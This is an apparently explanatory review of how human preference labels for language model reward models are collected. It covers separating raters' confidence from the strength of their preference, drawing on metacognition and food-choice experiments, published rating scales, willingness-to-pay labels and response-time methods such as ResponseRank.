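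These scores need a lot of data. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested 17 of them on six public datasets of two-choice tasks. One test artificially lowered confidence on a few correct answers and raised it on a few wrong ones. Altering the confidence ratings for 2% of answers reduced the scores by an average of 1.04 standard deviations of their normal fluctuation when each score used 400 answers, but by only 0.35 when it used 50. Many of the scores depended strongly on task performance. Most also had poor test-retest reliability, meaning that a person's score on one occasion only weakly predicted their score on another. A short screening test is therefore unlikely to show which raters' confidence can be trusted.

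The standard methods also assume that all the judgements are about equally hard, but a batch of preference labels may mix pairs in which one response contains an obvious overdose with pairs of barely distinguishable thank-you notes. A rater who says "sure" on the easy pairs and "unsure" on the hard ones will score well even if they can't tell which of the hard ones they got wrong. That rater's confidence would still help a developer filter the whole batch, but not find the mistakes among pairs of similar difficulty.

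### Choices with no right answer

When someone chooses between two snacks, no outside authority can mark the choice as right or wrong. Researchers instead check whether the person makes the same choice when the pair comes up again, or whether the choice agrees with the values the person gave the two snacks separately.

Neither overall ratings nor repeated choices are a perfect substitute for the truth. In Lee and Hare's experiment, 77% of choices agreed with the overall ratings. The other 23% count as errors by that standard, but some of them may be improvements on the ratings. In *Trading mental effort for confidence in the metacognitive control of value-based decision-making*, Lee and Daunizeau (2021) argue that people begin with rough estimates of value and reassess them while thinking about the choice. Using repeated choices avoids relying on the ratings, but a rater with any stable habit,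 such as always preferring the longer answer, would score perfectly.

Researchers can also use the separate values to plot how often people choose an item against its lead in value, once for high-confidence choices and once for low-confidence choices. If confidence reflects the quality of the decision, the high-confidence curve should be steeper, because people should choose the higher-valued item more often for the same lead in value. *Confidence in value-based choice* (De Martino, Fleming, Garrett and colleagues, 2013) reports this pattern for choices between foods. Fleming and Lau caution that the difference in slopes may still depend on a person's bias and general performance.

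### Confidence when the value difference stays the same

Confidence would add little to an intensity rating if it depended only on the difference in value between the options. Brus, Aebersold and colleagues (2021), in *Sources of confidence in value-based choice*, tested what else affects it. They asked 33 people to rate how much they wanted to eat each of 64 foods, then asked them without warning to rate the foods again. They used the gap between a food's two ratings as a measure of noise. Each person then made up to 240 choices between foods whose average ratings differed by 5 to 20% of the scale, and marked their confidence on a line from "Not at all" to "Totally". To make the choices matter, the experimenters gave participants a food to eat at the end.

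Brus and colleagues called a choice consistent if the chosen food had the higher average rating. They estimated how each of three features of a pair affected consistency and confidence, holding the other two fixed. The coefficients below are standardised, but the two columns come from different kinds of regression, so coefficients can only be compared within a column.

| Feature of the pair | Effect on consistency | Effect on confidence |
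|---|---|---|
| Larger difference between the ratings | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| More variable ratings | −0.15 | 0.01 (not reliable) |
| Higher total of the ratings | 0.01 (not reliable) | 0.28 |

People chose less consistently between foods they had rated erratically, but they were no less confident in those choices. An ideal rater would have been less confident. Two ratings per food give only a crude measure of noise, which could hide a small effect on confidence, but the same measure was good enough to predict consistency. The people in this experiment seem to have been unaware of much of the noise in their own valuations, rather like the rater whose cutpoint never moves.

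By contrast, the total of the ratings predicted confidence but not consistency. People were more confident when choosing between two favourite foods than between two dull ones with the same difference in ratings. *Decision makers consider all options in choice triplets* (2025) reports the same pattern for choices among three options, where the average value of the set predicted confidence, with a coefficient of 0.28, but not consistency. The coefficient for the value difference in the experiment by Brus and colleagues may be small partly because the design included only small differences.

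The wording of the task can reverse the effect of total value on confidence. In *Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value* (2020), 31 hungry people were shown pairs of snacks and chose sometimes the one they wanted to eat and sometimes the one they wanted to avoid. Their confidence rose with the total value of the pair when they chose what to eat, and fell with it when they chose what to avoid. If raters of language model answers behave similarly, they will be more confident about two excellent answers than two poor ones when asked which is better, and less confident when asked which is worse. When raters are asked which is better, keeping only confident labels would therefore tilt the dataset towards prompts that the model already answers well.

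Lee and Coricelli instead studied noise by asking people how certain they were of each rating. With the value difference held fixed, people were more confident in choices between items whose values they felt certain of. The effect was small, with a coefficient of 0.068 compared with 0.276 for the value difference. Certainty about the chosen item alone had a larger coefficient, 0.132, while certainty about the rejected item had no reliable effect.

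This finding and the null result from Brus and colleagues could both be correct, because felt certainty is only loosely related to how much ratings vary. The total value of the pair could also explain the difference. Lee and Coricelli's participants felt more certain about foods they liked (correlation 0.254), and the regression did not control for total value, so some of the apparent effect of certainty may come from liking both foods. The triplet study controlled for average value and still found that certainty raised confidence, but the effect was barely significant (coefficient 0.13, p = 0.047).

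Attention may be a more useful source of confidence. Brus and colleagues tracked participants' eyes and fitted a model in which people partly neglect whichever food they are not looking at, giving it a weight from 0 (ignored) to 1 (fully considered). When this weight could vary from choice to choice, its correlation with confidence was 0.54, and 0.47 in data from an earlier study of 28 people in Britain. Brus and colleagues conclude that people can tell when they have made a lazy comparison. The model was fitted to confidence as well as choices, response times and gaze, so the weight isn't an independent measure of effort. Still, if raters know that they skimmed one of two answers, that is worth reporting.

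### Uncertainty about the size of a difference

The confidence reports in these experiments concern a direction, but economists have also studied people's confidence about quantities. Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, define cognitive uncertainty as a person's own estimate of the chance that their best decision lies outside a narrow band around the one they made. In one experiment, 500 people named the sure payment they considered as good as a lottery ticket, such as a 25% chance of $20. They then stated how certain they were that the ticket's true value to them lay within 50 cents of the payment they had named. They expressed some uncertainty about 83% of their valuations.

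The reports of uncertainty were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.70 between the two times people saw the same lottery. People who felt less certain also gave noisier valuations, changing them more between the two occasions, but this correlation was only 0.27. Part of the stability probably reflects personal habits in using the scale. Differences between people accounted for about half of the variation in reported uncertainty, and women reported 5 to 11 percentage points more uncertainty than men, depending on the task. A single confidence threshold for all raters could therefore discard more of women's labels even if those labels were no worse.

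Uncertain people also gave less extreme answers. Among people who reported no uncertainty, each extra percentage point in the chance of winning raised the stated value of a ticket by about 0.73% of the prize. At 50% uncertainty, the increase was about 0.40%. Uncertain people thus overvalued long shots and undervalued near-certainties, compared with people who felt sure. Enke and Graeber describe the pattern with a weighted average:

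average answer = λ × best answer + (1 − λ) × default

In this formula, the default is the middling answer a person would give without thinking, and the weight λ falls as noise increases. Applied to preference intensity, the formula implies that doubt will distort reports of size. Two raters might grade differences from 0 to 10 and share a default of 4. For a true difference of 10, a rater with a λ of 0.9 reports 9.4 on average and one with a λ of 0.3 reports 5.8. For a true difference of 1, they report 1.3 and 3.1. The noisier rater appears to see less contrast between an overdose and a typo, although both raters are trying to answer the same question about size.

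When Enke and Graeber replaced plain percentages with arithmetic, writing 10% as (7 × 6 / 2 − 11)%, people became more uncertain and their answers moved further towards the middle. This is evidence that complexity contributes to the shift, though they do not claim that feeling uncertain causes it. Long or technical answers could have the same effect on graded labels, which makes a middling grade hard to interpret. Lee and Coricelli found that people were almost always highly certain when they rated a snack very high or very low, but those who gave middling ratings were sometimes sure that the snack was middling and sometimes had little idea.

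### From snacks to long answers

Participants in the food experiments reported their own tastes, and in the study by Brus and colleagues their choices affected what they would actually eat. A paid rater usually judges on behalf of other people, often by following written guidelines, and doesn't have to live with the result. The rater's doubt can therefore be about the facts, what users would want, or what the guidelines require. None of these has a clear counterpart in choosing a snack. The lottery and belief experiments come closer to doubt about the facts, since participants had to work something out, but they received all the information they needed in a line or two.

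The other large difference is that raters have to read. Lee and Coricelli's participants took under five seconds on average to rate a snack, and they could see everything relevant in one picture. Two long answers may differ in a single sentence near the end. Brus and colleagues excluded any choice in which a participant had not looked at both foods, but a labelling interface may accept a preference from someone who never reached the second answer. They also found that people notice when they have compared options lazily, which suggests that such a rater might admit to doubt if asked. A rater who reads both answers carefully but overlooks a wrong dose is less likely to report doubt, because that rater has no reason to feel unsure.

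Repeating judgements is also harder with text. People can rate 64 foods twice in one sitting without remembering where they put the slider, but a rater may well remember a striking answer and the label they gave it. The second label would then match the first even if the first was little better than a guess, making the rater look more reliable than they are. A developer can avoid this on factual prompts by comparing confident labels with an expert's verdict, but repeated choices and separate ratings are still the only standards available for matters of taste, such as the thank-you notes.

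## Wording the questions put to raters

A small change in wording can turn a label of preference intensity into a label of rater confidence. Lambert's lecture on preference data lists the interface and the framing of the comparison among the things a reward model compresses into one number. Published scales differ considerably in both, and most leave some room for raters to mix how strongly they prefer a response with how sure they are of that preference.

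### What the published scales ask

The plainest confidence scale is in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), OpenAI's early work on summarising Reddit posts. Labellers compared two summaries by marking, on a nine-point scale, how sure they were that one was better than the other. The question did not refer to the size of the difference, so a labeller who found a typo in one of two otherwise identical summaries should have marked the end of the scale favouring the other.

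The released records store a number in a field called "confidence". In the sample record that OpenAI published with the data, the choice is 1 and the confidence is 8. If the summaries are numbered 0 and 1, the 8 could be a position near the second summary's end of the scale or a high level of confidence in whichever summary the labeller chose. Anyone reusing the field should check whether low values go with choice 0, because if they do, the number is a position on the scale and a 1 indicates as much confidence as a 9.

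In *Llama 2*, Meta's Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) instead had annotators choose a response and then say whether it was "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". The first three levels describe the size of the preference, but the last combines a negligible preference with an uncertain one. The earlier typo example belongs there because the difference is trivial, and the contradictory doses belong there because the rater can't tell which answer is right. Llama 2's reward models were least accurate on this level, as one would expect whether raters meant "negligibly better" or "unsure".

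For Llama 3, Meta changed the lowest level to "marginally better". According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), annotators chose among the four levels by how much more they preferred the chosen response. This question isolates intensity better, but raters can no longer record doubt on the scale. Meta then trained only on pairs rated at the top two levels and discarded the rest because it treated their responses as similar. If a rater chose "slightly better" out of caution for the pair with contradictory doses, Meta would have discarded that pair even though its responses were not similar.

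In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) gave Nvidia's raters six options, from "Response 1 is much better than Response 2" to the opposite, plus "Neither response is valid", with no option for a tie. The written guidelines reserve "slightly better" for minor differences or matters of personal preference, where both responses are equally correct and follow the instructions equally well. "Better" covers, among other cases, a clear preference for one response when the other is still appropriate. "Much better" applies when only one response is correct or only one follows the instructions.

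Definitions like these help different raters use the levels in the same way. But they mostly describe the kind of flaw and not its consequences, so a response counts as "much better" whether the other one gets a drug dose wrong or a film's release date. The guidelines also mix some hesitation into the levels. Their example of "better" is a pair about renewable energy, and the sample justification is only that one "could consider" the first response better. Raters who doubt a fact are told to search the internet, which is a better remedy than giving a low grade. They could also skip tasks they felt unable to judge, so some of their doubt shows up only as missing labels.

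MultiPref is a dataset of about 10,000 response pairs, each judged by four annotators. According to *Diverging Preferences*, annotators chose the response they preferred or marked a tie, then said whether their choice was significantly or only slightly better.

The table shows where two of the earlier examples would probably land if raters followed each scale's wording.

| Scale | Typo (sure, small difference) | Contradictory doses (unsure, large difference) |
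|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries | near one end | near the middle |
| Llama 2 | negligibly better / unsure | negligibly better / unsure |
| Llama 3 | marginally better | no level fits |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | slightly better | much better, after looking up the dose |
| MultiPref | slightly better | slightly better, significantly better or a tie |

### Ties, doubt and forced choices

Raters need separate boxes for "about the same" and "not sure", because a developer can't tell the two cases apart afterwards if one box covers both. When a rater judges two thank-you notes equally good, the reward model should give them similar scores, and a soft label of 0.5 would push it that way. But if a rater doesn't know which of two answers gives the right dose, the same label would teach the model to score a safe answer and a dangerous one alike.

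Raters also need an option for when both responses are bad. In one example from Nvidia's guidelines, the question is what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco. The two responses are 8 pm and 10 pm, both wrong. A rater without the "neither" option might call this a tie, which would look the same in the data as a tie between two perfect answers. Meta handled a similar problem by collecting a separate safety label. In 35% of its safety comparisons both responses were unsafe, which the preference alone would not have shown.

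Wang and colleagues left out a tie option so that raters couldn't avoid choosing and would look harder at small differences. The raters had already scored each response separately for helpfulness on a five-point scale. Among pairs with equal helpfulness scores, 45.5% still showed a consistent preference in the direct comparison. The comparison picked up differences that the scores missed, though it might have picked up many of them even with a tie option.

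Weak leanings can also be useful when there are many of them. Suppose each rater has a 55% chance of choosing the right dose. The majority of three independent raters is right 57% of the time, hardly better than one rater, but the majority of 101 is right 84% of the time. Few developers would pay for 101 raters, but a reward model that learns from many similar pairs gets some of the same benefit. Stiennon and colleagues found that their lower-confidence labels helped the reward model less than the high-confidence ones, but that including them was still better than omitting them. By contrast, in the experiment described earlier with labels from a small language model, keeping only the most confident labels improved the result. Whether to discard doubtful labels is therefore best tested on the data at hand.

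When raters are forced to choose, they must break ties somehow. Under Nvidia's guidelines, they should prefer the shorter answer when everything else is equal. The resulting "slightly better" label reflects the length rule, but a reward model can't distinguish it from a real preference. Without a rule, raters may fall back on habits such as favouring the answer they read last. In the HelpSteer2-Preference data, the second response won 41.6% of tasks and the first 36.5%. Most of that gap came from "slightly better" ratings, where the figures were 18.5% and 14.8%. Wang and colleagues note that stronger models may have produced more of the second responses, so rater habits don't necessarily explain the gap. Some raters wrote in their justifications that the two responses were equal, even though the form had no such option.

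A developer can keep most of the benefit of forced choice by offering "equally good" and "I can't tell" as separate options, then asking raters who select "I can't tell" which answer they would pick if they had to. The developer can still train on these forced choices, but they are recorded as forced.

### Two questions after the choice

After a rater has picked the response they prefer, two more questions can measure intensity and confidence separately. The wording below is untested and is meant as a starting point for a pilot.

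1. "Which answer would serve the person who asked better?" The options are A, B, "equally good", "both unacceptable" and "I can't tell". Raters who can't tell also see: "If you had to choose, which would you pick?"
2. "Suppose the answer you picked really is better. What would it cost the person to get the other one instead?" The options are "nothing they would notice", "some time or annoyance", "they would fail at what they were trying to do" and "serious harm to their health, finances or safety".
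3. "What is the chance that a careful expert, with time to check both answers, would pick the same one as you?" The options are 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 99%.

Without the word "suppose" in the second question, a careful rater may understate the difference to allow for having picked the wrong answer, and the contradictory doses would then look like the typo again. With it, the doses get the highest level of harm and a 50 or 60% chance that the rater picked the right answer, while the typo gets the lowest level and 99%. The recognised overdose and the thank-you notes have the other two combinations of harm and confidence, so all four pairs get different labels.

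Raters state their confidence as a percentage chance because phrases such as "fairly sure" mean different things to different people. An expert who later checks a sample of the labels marked 80% should agree with about 80% of them. The options start at 50% because a rater who thinks the other answer is more likely to be right should switch to it. Raters who choose "equally good" skip the second question. In the third, they give the chance, from 0 to 100%, that the expert would also call it a tie.

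There may be no expert to consult on matters of taste. *Diverging Preferences* attributes most of the disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 to causes such as length, format or vague prompts, rather than to raters' mistakes. For prompts about taste, the third question could be: "If you saw this pair again in a month and had forgotten your answer, what is the chance that you would pick the same one?" A developer can check the answers by repeating some pairs, but they measure only how stable the choice is. Someone with a firm but false belief about a dose can truthfully say 99%, so factual prompts should use the expert version. Asking how many other raters would agree measures expected agreement rather than the rater's own confidence.

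The question about direction has to come first because the other questions refer to it. The question about size comes second because it asks raters to suppose their choice is right, which may be hard if they have just put the chance of that at 55%. But raters who have just described serious harm may then become more cautious about the direction. Swapping the size and confidence questions for a random half of the pilot would show how much the order affects the answers.

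Some developers add steps before the comparison that take far longer than two extra clicks. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers write down what they took each summary to mean before seeing the original post, because the post can make an ambiguous summary seem clear. Nvidia's raters scored the responses separately before comparing them.

The closest published figure for the extra time follow-up questions take is from Whitfill and Slocum, whose labellers estimated that adding an amount of money to each choice took 6 to 10% longer. If two follow-up questions take ten seconds each, they add 7% to a five-minute comparison and 33% to a one-minute comparison. For short answers, a developer might ask the follow-up questions on a random third of the comparisons and use the time saved to collect more comparisons.

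### Individual habits

Concrete descriptions of each level reduce differences in how raters use a scale, but they don't remove them. Training also helps. For some comparisons during paid training, Stiennon and colleagues immediately told labellers which summary the researchers had chosen and why. After training, 10 to 20% of each labeller's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could compare labellers on the same pairs.

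The researchers also found, for each labeller, the confidence level above which the labels agreed with the researchers' own 80% of the time on average. This might be 7 for a cautious labeller and 9 for a bold one. They used these personal thresholds to select the comparisons on which they judged competing reward models. The same method works for stated probabilities wherever an expert's answers are available for comparison. The size of a preference has no such outside standard, so a developer has to look for raters whose answers on the shared pairs are consistently higher or lower than everyone else's.

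Pay can also shape raters' habits. Whitfill and Slocum paid about $15 an hour with bonuses for agreeing with other labellers, which gives people a reason to guess the popular answer. A bonus for stated probabilities should instead reward honesty, for example by deducting the squared error. Suppose a rater believes there is an 80% chance that the expert will agree. If the rater states 80%, the deduction is 0.2² = 0.04 if the expert agrees and 0.8² = 0.64 otherwise, or 0.16 on average. If the rater states 100%, the deduction is 0 if the expert agrees and 1 otherwise, or 0.20 on average, so the rater loses more by exaggerating.

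### Sliders

A slider allows finer distinctions than four levels. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, used one to teach a robot how to serve a drink. People watched videos of two possible movements and set a slider anywhere from −1 to 1, in steps of 0.1, with 0 meaning no preference. The model assumes that, apart from noise,

slider position = difference in reward / (α × largest possible difference)

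until the slider reaches its end. The number α, between 0 and 1, describes a personal habit. If two people both see a difference that is 35% of the largest possible one, a person with an α of 1 moves the slider to 0.35 and a person with an α of 0.5 moves it to 0.7. The algorithm estimates α together with the person's preferences, so it can correct for the habit.

In two studies, with 18 and 14 people, Wilde and colleagues compared the slider with three buttons, one of them "About Equal". After ten questions of each kind, the slider data predicted further slider answers better than the button data did (p < 0.001). But people found the buttons easier to use and didn't find the slider more expressive. There was also no significant difference in how well they liked the movement the robot finally chose.

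The slider was also noisy. From pilot trials, Wilde and colleagues set the standard deviation of people's placements at 0.35, over a third of the distance from the middle to the end, so steps of 0.1 overstate the precision of the ratings. Everyone in the robot study judged versions of one task, so "the largest possible difference" had a fairly stable meaning. A rater comparing language model responses may stretch or shrink the scale when moving from recipes to contracts.

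### Willingness to pay

Money could serve as a consistent unit across topics, from recipes to contracts. Whitfill and Slocum asked labellers to put the better response on top and enter the most they would happily pay to get it instead of the other. At any higher price, they should prefer to keep the money and accept the worse response. Five labellers, some undergraduates and some freelancers, gave over 25,000 such judgements on pairs from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. One pair, rated 6.34 after rescaling, compared a full answer about data structures with a response containing only a spreadsheet error. Another, rated 0.13, compared two accurate answers about the nuclear family, one of which was more formal and informative.

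Whitfill and Slocum prove that orderings do not suffice. Suppose two models differ on two prompts, with the first better on one and the second better on the other. Two people agree about which response is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more, so they prefer different models. Because their directional labels are identical, any algorithm that uses only those labels must choose the same model for both people, and it will be wrong for one of them. Amounts of money would distinguish the two people. They also prove that, with amounts for every pair of responses, training a reward model to match the amounts leads to the preferred model, provided that value is proportional to money.

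The most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts. Labellers gave the direction and amount of their preference on each prompt, then said which model they preferred overall. Training on the amounts favoured the labeller's preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, against 83% for training on directions alone. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, training on amounts favoured the preferred model 92% of the time and training on directions 33%. This is good evidence that the amounts reflect how people weigh one prompt against another, although Whitfill and Slocum had piloted several versions and expanded the one with promising results.

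Full-scale training gave weaker results. On held-out pairs, a model trained on the amounts favoured the preferred response 51.6% of the time, and one trained on directions 51.1%, both close to chance. Weighting the pairs by the amounts widened the gap to 56.7% against 52.8%. The model trained on amounts did worse on differences of style (55.6% against 66.7%), as one would expect if training on amounts favours substance over style. A simulation produced a 50% higher average reward, but its labels were exact reward differences rather than human estimates.

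Money has several drawbacks as a unit. Nobody in the study paid anything. Whitfill and Slocum cite earlier research in which real and hypothetical payments did not differ greatly, but few people have any experience of paying for a better answer to a stranger's question. A dollar is also worth more to some labellers than to others, so they divide each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation. This only changes the unit for any one labeller, but it can erase real differences between labellers. If one labeller receives medical questions and another receives thank-you notes, the correction makes their amounts equally spread out, as though a better answer mattered as much for the notes as for the medical questions. The labellers had no training pairs in common, so it is impossible to tell from those amounts whether a labeller was generous or had more serious pairs.

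Asking raters what they would pay doesn't separate intensity from confidence either. If one unit of quality is worth a dollar, a rater who pays for the expected benefit will offer about a dollar to avoid the typo and about the same to get whichever of the contradictory doses they prefer. To measure intensity, the question about money needs the same "suppose" clause as the question about harm, along with a separate question about confidence.

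Whitfill and Slocum also tried a non-monetary unit, in which one reference improvement counts as 1 and labellers rate every other improvement against it. Labellers' wealth then affects the ratings less, but labellers who disagree about the value of the reference improvement will still give different numbers for the same pair. The released dataset combines answers in money and answers in this unit.

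## Inferring intensity from response times and second-order comparisons

The questions in the previous section all require extra effort from raters, whereas labelling software can record how long a choice takes without any. People tend to choose faster when they strongly prefer one option. If that holds for comparisons of language model responses, response times could reveal preference intensity.

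### How evidence builds up to a choice

Psychologists explain the link with the drift-diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff proposed in 1978. A rater comparing A with B keeps a running balance of evidence, which starts at zero. The balance drifts at a rate v, the value of A minus the value of B, while random noise pushes it up and down. The rater chooses A if the balance reaches a boundary at +a, and B if it reaches one at −a. A more cautious rater has a larger a and so waits for more evidence, which makes their choices slower but more consistent.

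If the noise has a variance of 1 per unit of time, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(2av)

mean decision time = (a / v) × tanh(av)

where tanh is an S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1. When v is zero, the mean time is a². The choice formula is the Bradley–Terry model with a reward gap of 2av. The table sets a to 1.

| Lead of A over B | Share choosing A | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
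| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

Response times add most when preferences are strong, because choices hardly distinguish a lead of 2 from a lead of 4. In 100 choices, a rater would pick the worse response about twice at a lead of 2 and probably never at a lead of 4, but the mean response time falls by almost half. By contrast, going from no lead to a lead of 0.5 moves the choice share by 23 percentage points and shortens the mean response time by only 8%.

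### What times add to choices

Score each choice as +1 for A and −1 for B. When the rater decides, the balance stands at +a or −a, so its average final position is a times the average choice. The balance got there at an average rate of v, so its average final position is also v times the mean decision time. Setting these equal gives

v / a = average choice / mean decision time

For a lead of 1, the average choice is 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76 and the mean time is 0.76, so the ratio is 1, which matches the lead. This argument doesn't depend on the amount of noise, so the ratio stays correct even if noise varies between prompts, a problem that choices alone cannot solve. The next table adds a hastier rater to the earlier example of two prompts on which 88% of choices favour the better response.

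| Case | Lead | Noise scale | Boundary | Share choosing the better response | Mean time | Average choice / mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small lead, little noise | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 1 |
| Large lead, more noise | 2 | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.38 | 2 |
| Small lead, hasty rater | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 88% | 0.38 | 2 |

Response times distinguish the small lead from the large one when the boundary stays the same. But the hasty rater, who sees only the small lead, produces exactly the same choices and times as a rater who sees the large one. The ratio therefore measures intensity only if caution is constant across the raters and prompts being compared, much as Bradley–Terry requires constant noise.

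A developer can instead assume that the noise variance is always 1 and let caution differ between raters. Choices then give 2av and times give v/a, and their product, 2v², does not depend on caution. If noise and caution both vary, the ambiguity returns. If noise is constant but the developer ignores differences in caution, a rater whose boundary is twice as far away will seem to have preferences twice as strong when estimated from choices alone, but half as strong when estimated from the ratio v/a.

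Recorded times also include non-decision time, such as the time it takes to perceive the options. This time may be roughly constant for pictures of food, but for text it depends on what the rater has to read.

### From repeated choices to reward models

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the ratio of choices to decision times to find a person's favourite option within a fixed amount of the person's time. The system repeatedly picks two options to show. For each pair, it divides the sum of the choices by the sum of the decision times, then fits a linear regression to these ratios using features of the options.

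Li and colleagues tested the system on three datasets of human choices and response times, by fitting a drift-diffusion model to each participant and simulating that participant's answers. The system picked the wrong favourite less often when it used response times than when it used choices alone. Using times also beat a strategy of asking mostly about close pairs, whose choices are more informative but take longer. Failing to subtract the non-decision time made little difference. Because the drift-diffusion model generated the answers, the simulations show how much response times help if the model is right, not whether people behave that way. Li and colleagues also warn that times from crowdworkers may be unreliable because their attention varies.

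The ratio requires averages, but most preference datasets have only one judgement per pair. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, deal with this by training one model to predict the mean time for each pair and another to make a first estimate of the reward gap. They then train the final reward model to minimise

(choice − (time − predicted time) × first estimate − reward gap × predicted time)²

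The middle term corrects for mistakes in the predicted time. Suppose the true gap is 1 and the true mean time is 0.76, but the predicted time is 0.6. Dividing the average choice by the predicted time would give an estimated gap of 0.76 / 0.6 = 1.27. With a first estimate of the gap of 0.9, the corrected loss gives (0.76 − 0.16 × 0.9) / 0.6 = 1.03. The correction works well if either the predicted time or the first estimate is nearly right.

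For linear reward functions, they prove that error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards when training uses only choices, but polynomially when it also uses response times. Their largest test used Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 AI-generated images. They simulated both choices and times from an existing reward model's scores, and their method recovered those scores more accurately than training on choices alone. The theory assumes that all raters share one reward function and one level of caution, a. If a is unknown, the method learns the reward divided by a, which is harmless if all raters have the same a but not if some are hastier than others.

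In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) trained transformers to predict a new rater's choices from a few examples, without retraining. They tested the method on real choices and response times from 42 people, who chose between options that each gave them one of two foods at random. With 16 examples from people outside the training group, adding response times raised accuracy from 63.1% to 70.5%. For people like those in training, accuracy rose from 67.5% to 71.0%. In a simulation with GPT-2, adding response times raised accuracy for new raters from 69.4% to 87.5% but lowered it for familiar ones from 92.5% to 90.5%.

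They also prove that a simplified transformer, which applies one fixed linear rule to a summary of the examples, can stay biased for some new raters however many binary choices it is given. They describe adaptation from binary labels as fundamentally impossible, but that conclusion is too broad. The analysis by Li and colleagues shows that, under the same Bradley–Terry assumptions, an ordinary logistic regression fitted to enough varied choices from the new rater would recover that person's reward function. The proof that response times remove the bias requires averages over many raters with identical preferences.

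### ResponseRank

Kaufmann and colleagues developed ResponseRank, a training method that uses only the order of response times, so it needs no formula linking time to intensity. Any other signal that tends to rise or fall with intensity can replace response time. The method has four steps.

1. Group the comparisons by rater, so that a slow rater's times are compared only with each other. Grouping by text length or labelling session is also possible.
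2. Within each group, sort the comparisons from strongest to weakest according to the signal. For response times, the fastest choice comes first.
3. Put an anchor with a fixed score of 0 at the bottom of the list.
4. Train the reward model so that its reward gaps, chosen response minus rejected response, reproduce this order.

The last step uses the Plackett–Luce model, which builds a ranking from the top down. At each position, the probability that an item comes next is e^score divided by the sum of e^score over all the items still unranked, including the anchor. The probability of the whole ranking is the product of these probabilities, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that product. Because every comparison is ranked above the anchor, training pushes every reward gap above 0, so the model learns which response is preferred as well as how strongly.

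Suppose a rater makes one choice in 5 seconds and another in 20, and the reward model assigns them reward gaps of 2 and 1. The probability of the correct ranking is e² / (e² + e + 1) × e / (e + 1), or 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49, and the loss is 0.72. If the model instead assigns the fast choice a gap of 1 and the slow choice a gap of 2, the probability falls to 0.22 and the loss rises to 1.5. The Bradley–Terry losses sum to 0.44 in both cases. When a group contains only one comparison, the Plackett–Luce probability becomes σ(reward gap), and ResponseRank is identical to Bradley–Terry training, so developers can mix in comparisons that have no strength signal.

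The ranking still doesn't measure the size of the gaps. In this model, a comparison with a gap of 2 ranks above one with a gap of 1 only 73% of the time. If a very reliable signal always puts them in the right order, training will push the two gaps more than 1 apart. Grouping by rater also hides whether one rater's pairs were more serious than another's, as does rescaling each labeller's amounts of money.

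In simulations with raters of different speeds, ResponseRank needed 61 to 83% as much data as Bradley–Terry training to reach the same accuracy. This advantage depended on dividing the raters into groups. When a drift-diffusion model generated the choices and response times, ResponseRank predicted 77.7% of choices correctly, against 76.3% for Bradley–Terry, but its accuracy fell to 69.9% when all the raters were in one group.

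### Which signals helped

Kaufmann and colleagues then tried three signals on MultiPref, a dataset in which four raters per pair say whether their preference is clear or slight. To imitate an ordinary dataset, they kept only the direction of one randomly chosen rater's preference for each pair and dropped ties. They trained reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B and repeated everything with 30 random seeds. They tested the models mainly on RewardBench 2, a reward model benchmark whose prompts differ from those in MultiPref.

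| Signal used to rank comparisons | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| None (Bradley–Terry) | 52.6 |
| Random order | 47.7 |
| Response time | 47.2 |
| Stated strength, clear or slight | 53.2 |
| Agreement between the four raters | 55.6 |

Agreement scored 3.0 points higher than Bradley–Terry and matched Bradley–Terry's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. Stated strength scored 0.6 points higher, which could easily be chance (p = 0.414). Response time did no better than a random order, and both scored about 5 points lower than using no signal, so a weak signal can make results worse.

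Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that MultiPref's response times are uninformative because they cover the whole task, in which raters also graded their preference, judged separate qualities and wrote justifications. The times also depended heavily on reading. For a typical rater, time had a correlation of 0.47 with text length but only −0.08 with agreement. When only texts of similar length were compared, the correlation with agreement weakened to −0.05. A simpler task might give better results, but raters would still have to read both responses. Recording only the time between finishing reading and choosing would be closer to the food experiments, although raters probably start deciding while they read long texts.

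They attribute the small gain from stated strength partly to noisy self-reports and partly to the two-level scale. Two "slight" labels can't be ranked against each other, and "slight" was the more common label, so a third of the comparisons could not be paired and fell back on Bradley–Terry. On held-out MultiPref pairs, stated strength beat the standard Bradley–Terry model, 73.9% to 70.9%. But Bradley–Terry reached 74.2% with two passes through the data instead of three, so that advantage may only reflect less overfitting.

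### What the agreement signal measures

The winning signal mixes stated intensity with agreement, so it isn't simply the share of raters who agree. It is the average of four raters' scores, where a clear preference counts as 1, a slight one as 0.5 and a tie as 0, with a minus sign if the rater favours the other response. Four raters who all slightly prefer the same response produce a score of 0.5, but three who clearly prefer it and one who clearly prefers the other produce the same score.

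Among the four invented pairs, the recognised overdose would score near 1, and the typo would score about 0.5 if raters graded it by size. Raters without medical training would split over the contradictory doses, so that pair would score near 0, like the thank-you notes. The signal fails to measure intensity for that pair, because a wrong dose matters far more than the choice between two thank-you notes.

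Changing the weight given to slight preferences from 0.5 to 0.25 or 0.75 had little effect on the results, so agreement may affect the results more than the grades do. Testing a weight of 1, which removes the grades completely, would have given a clearer answer.

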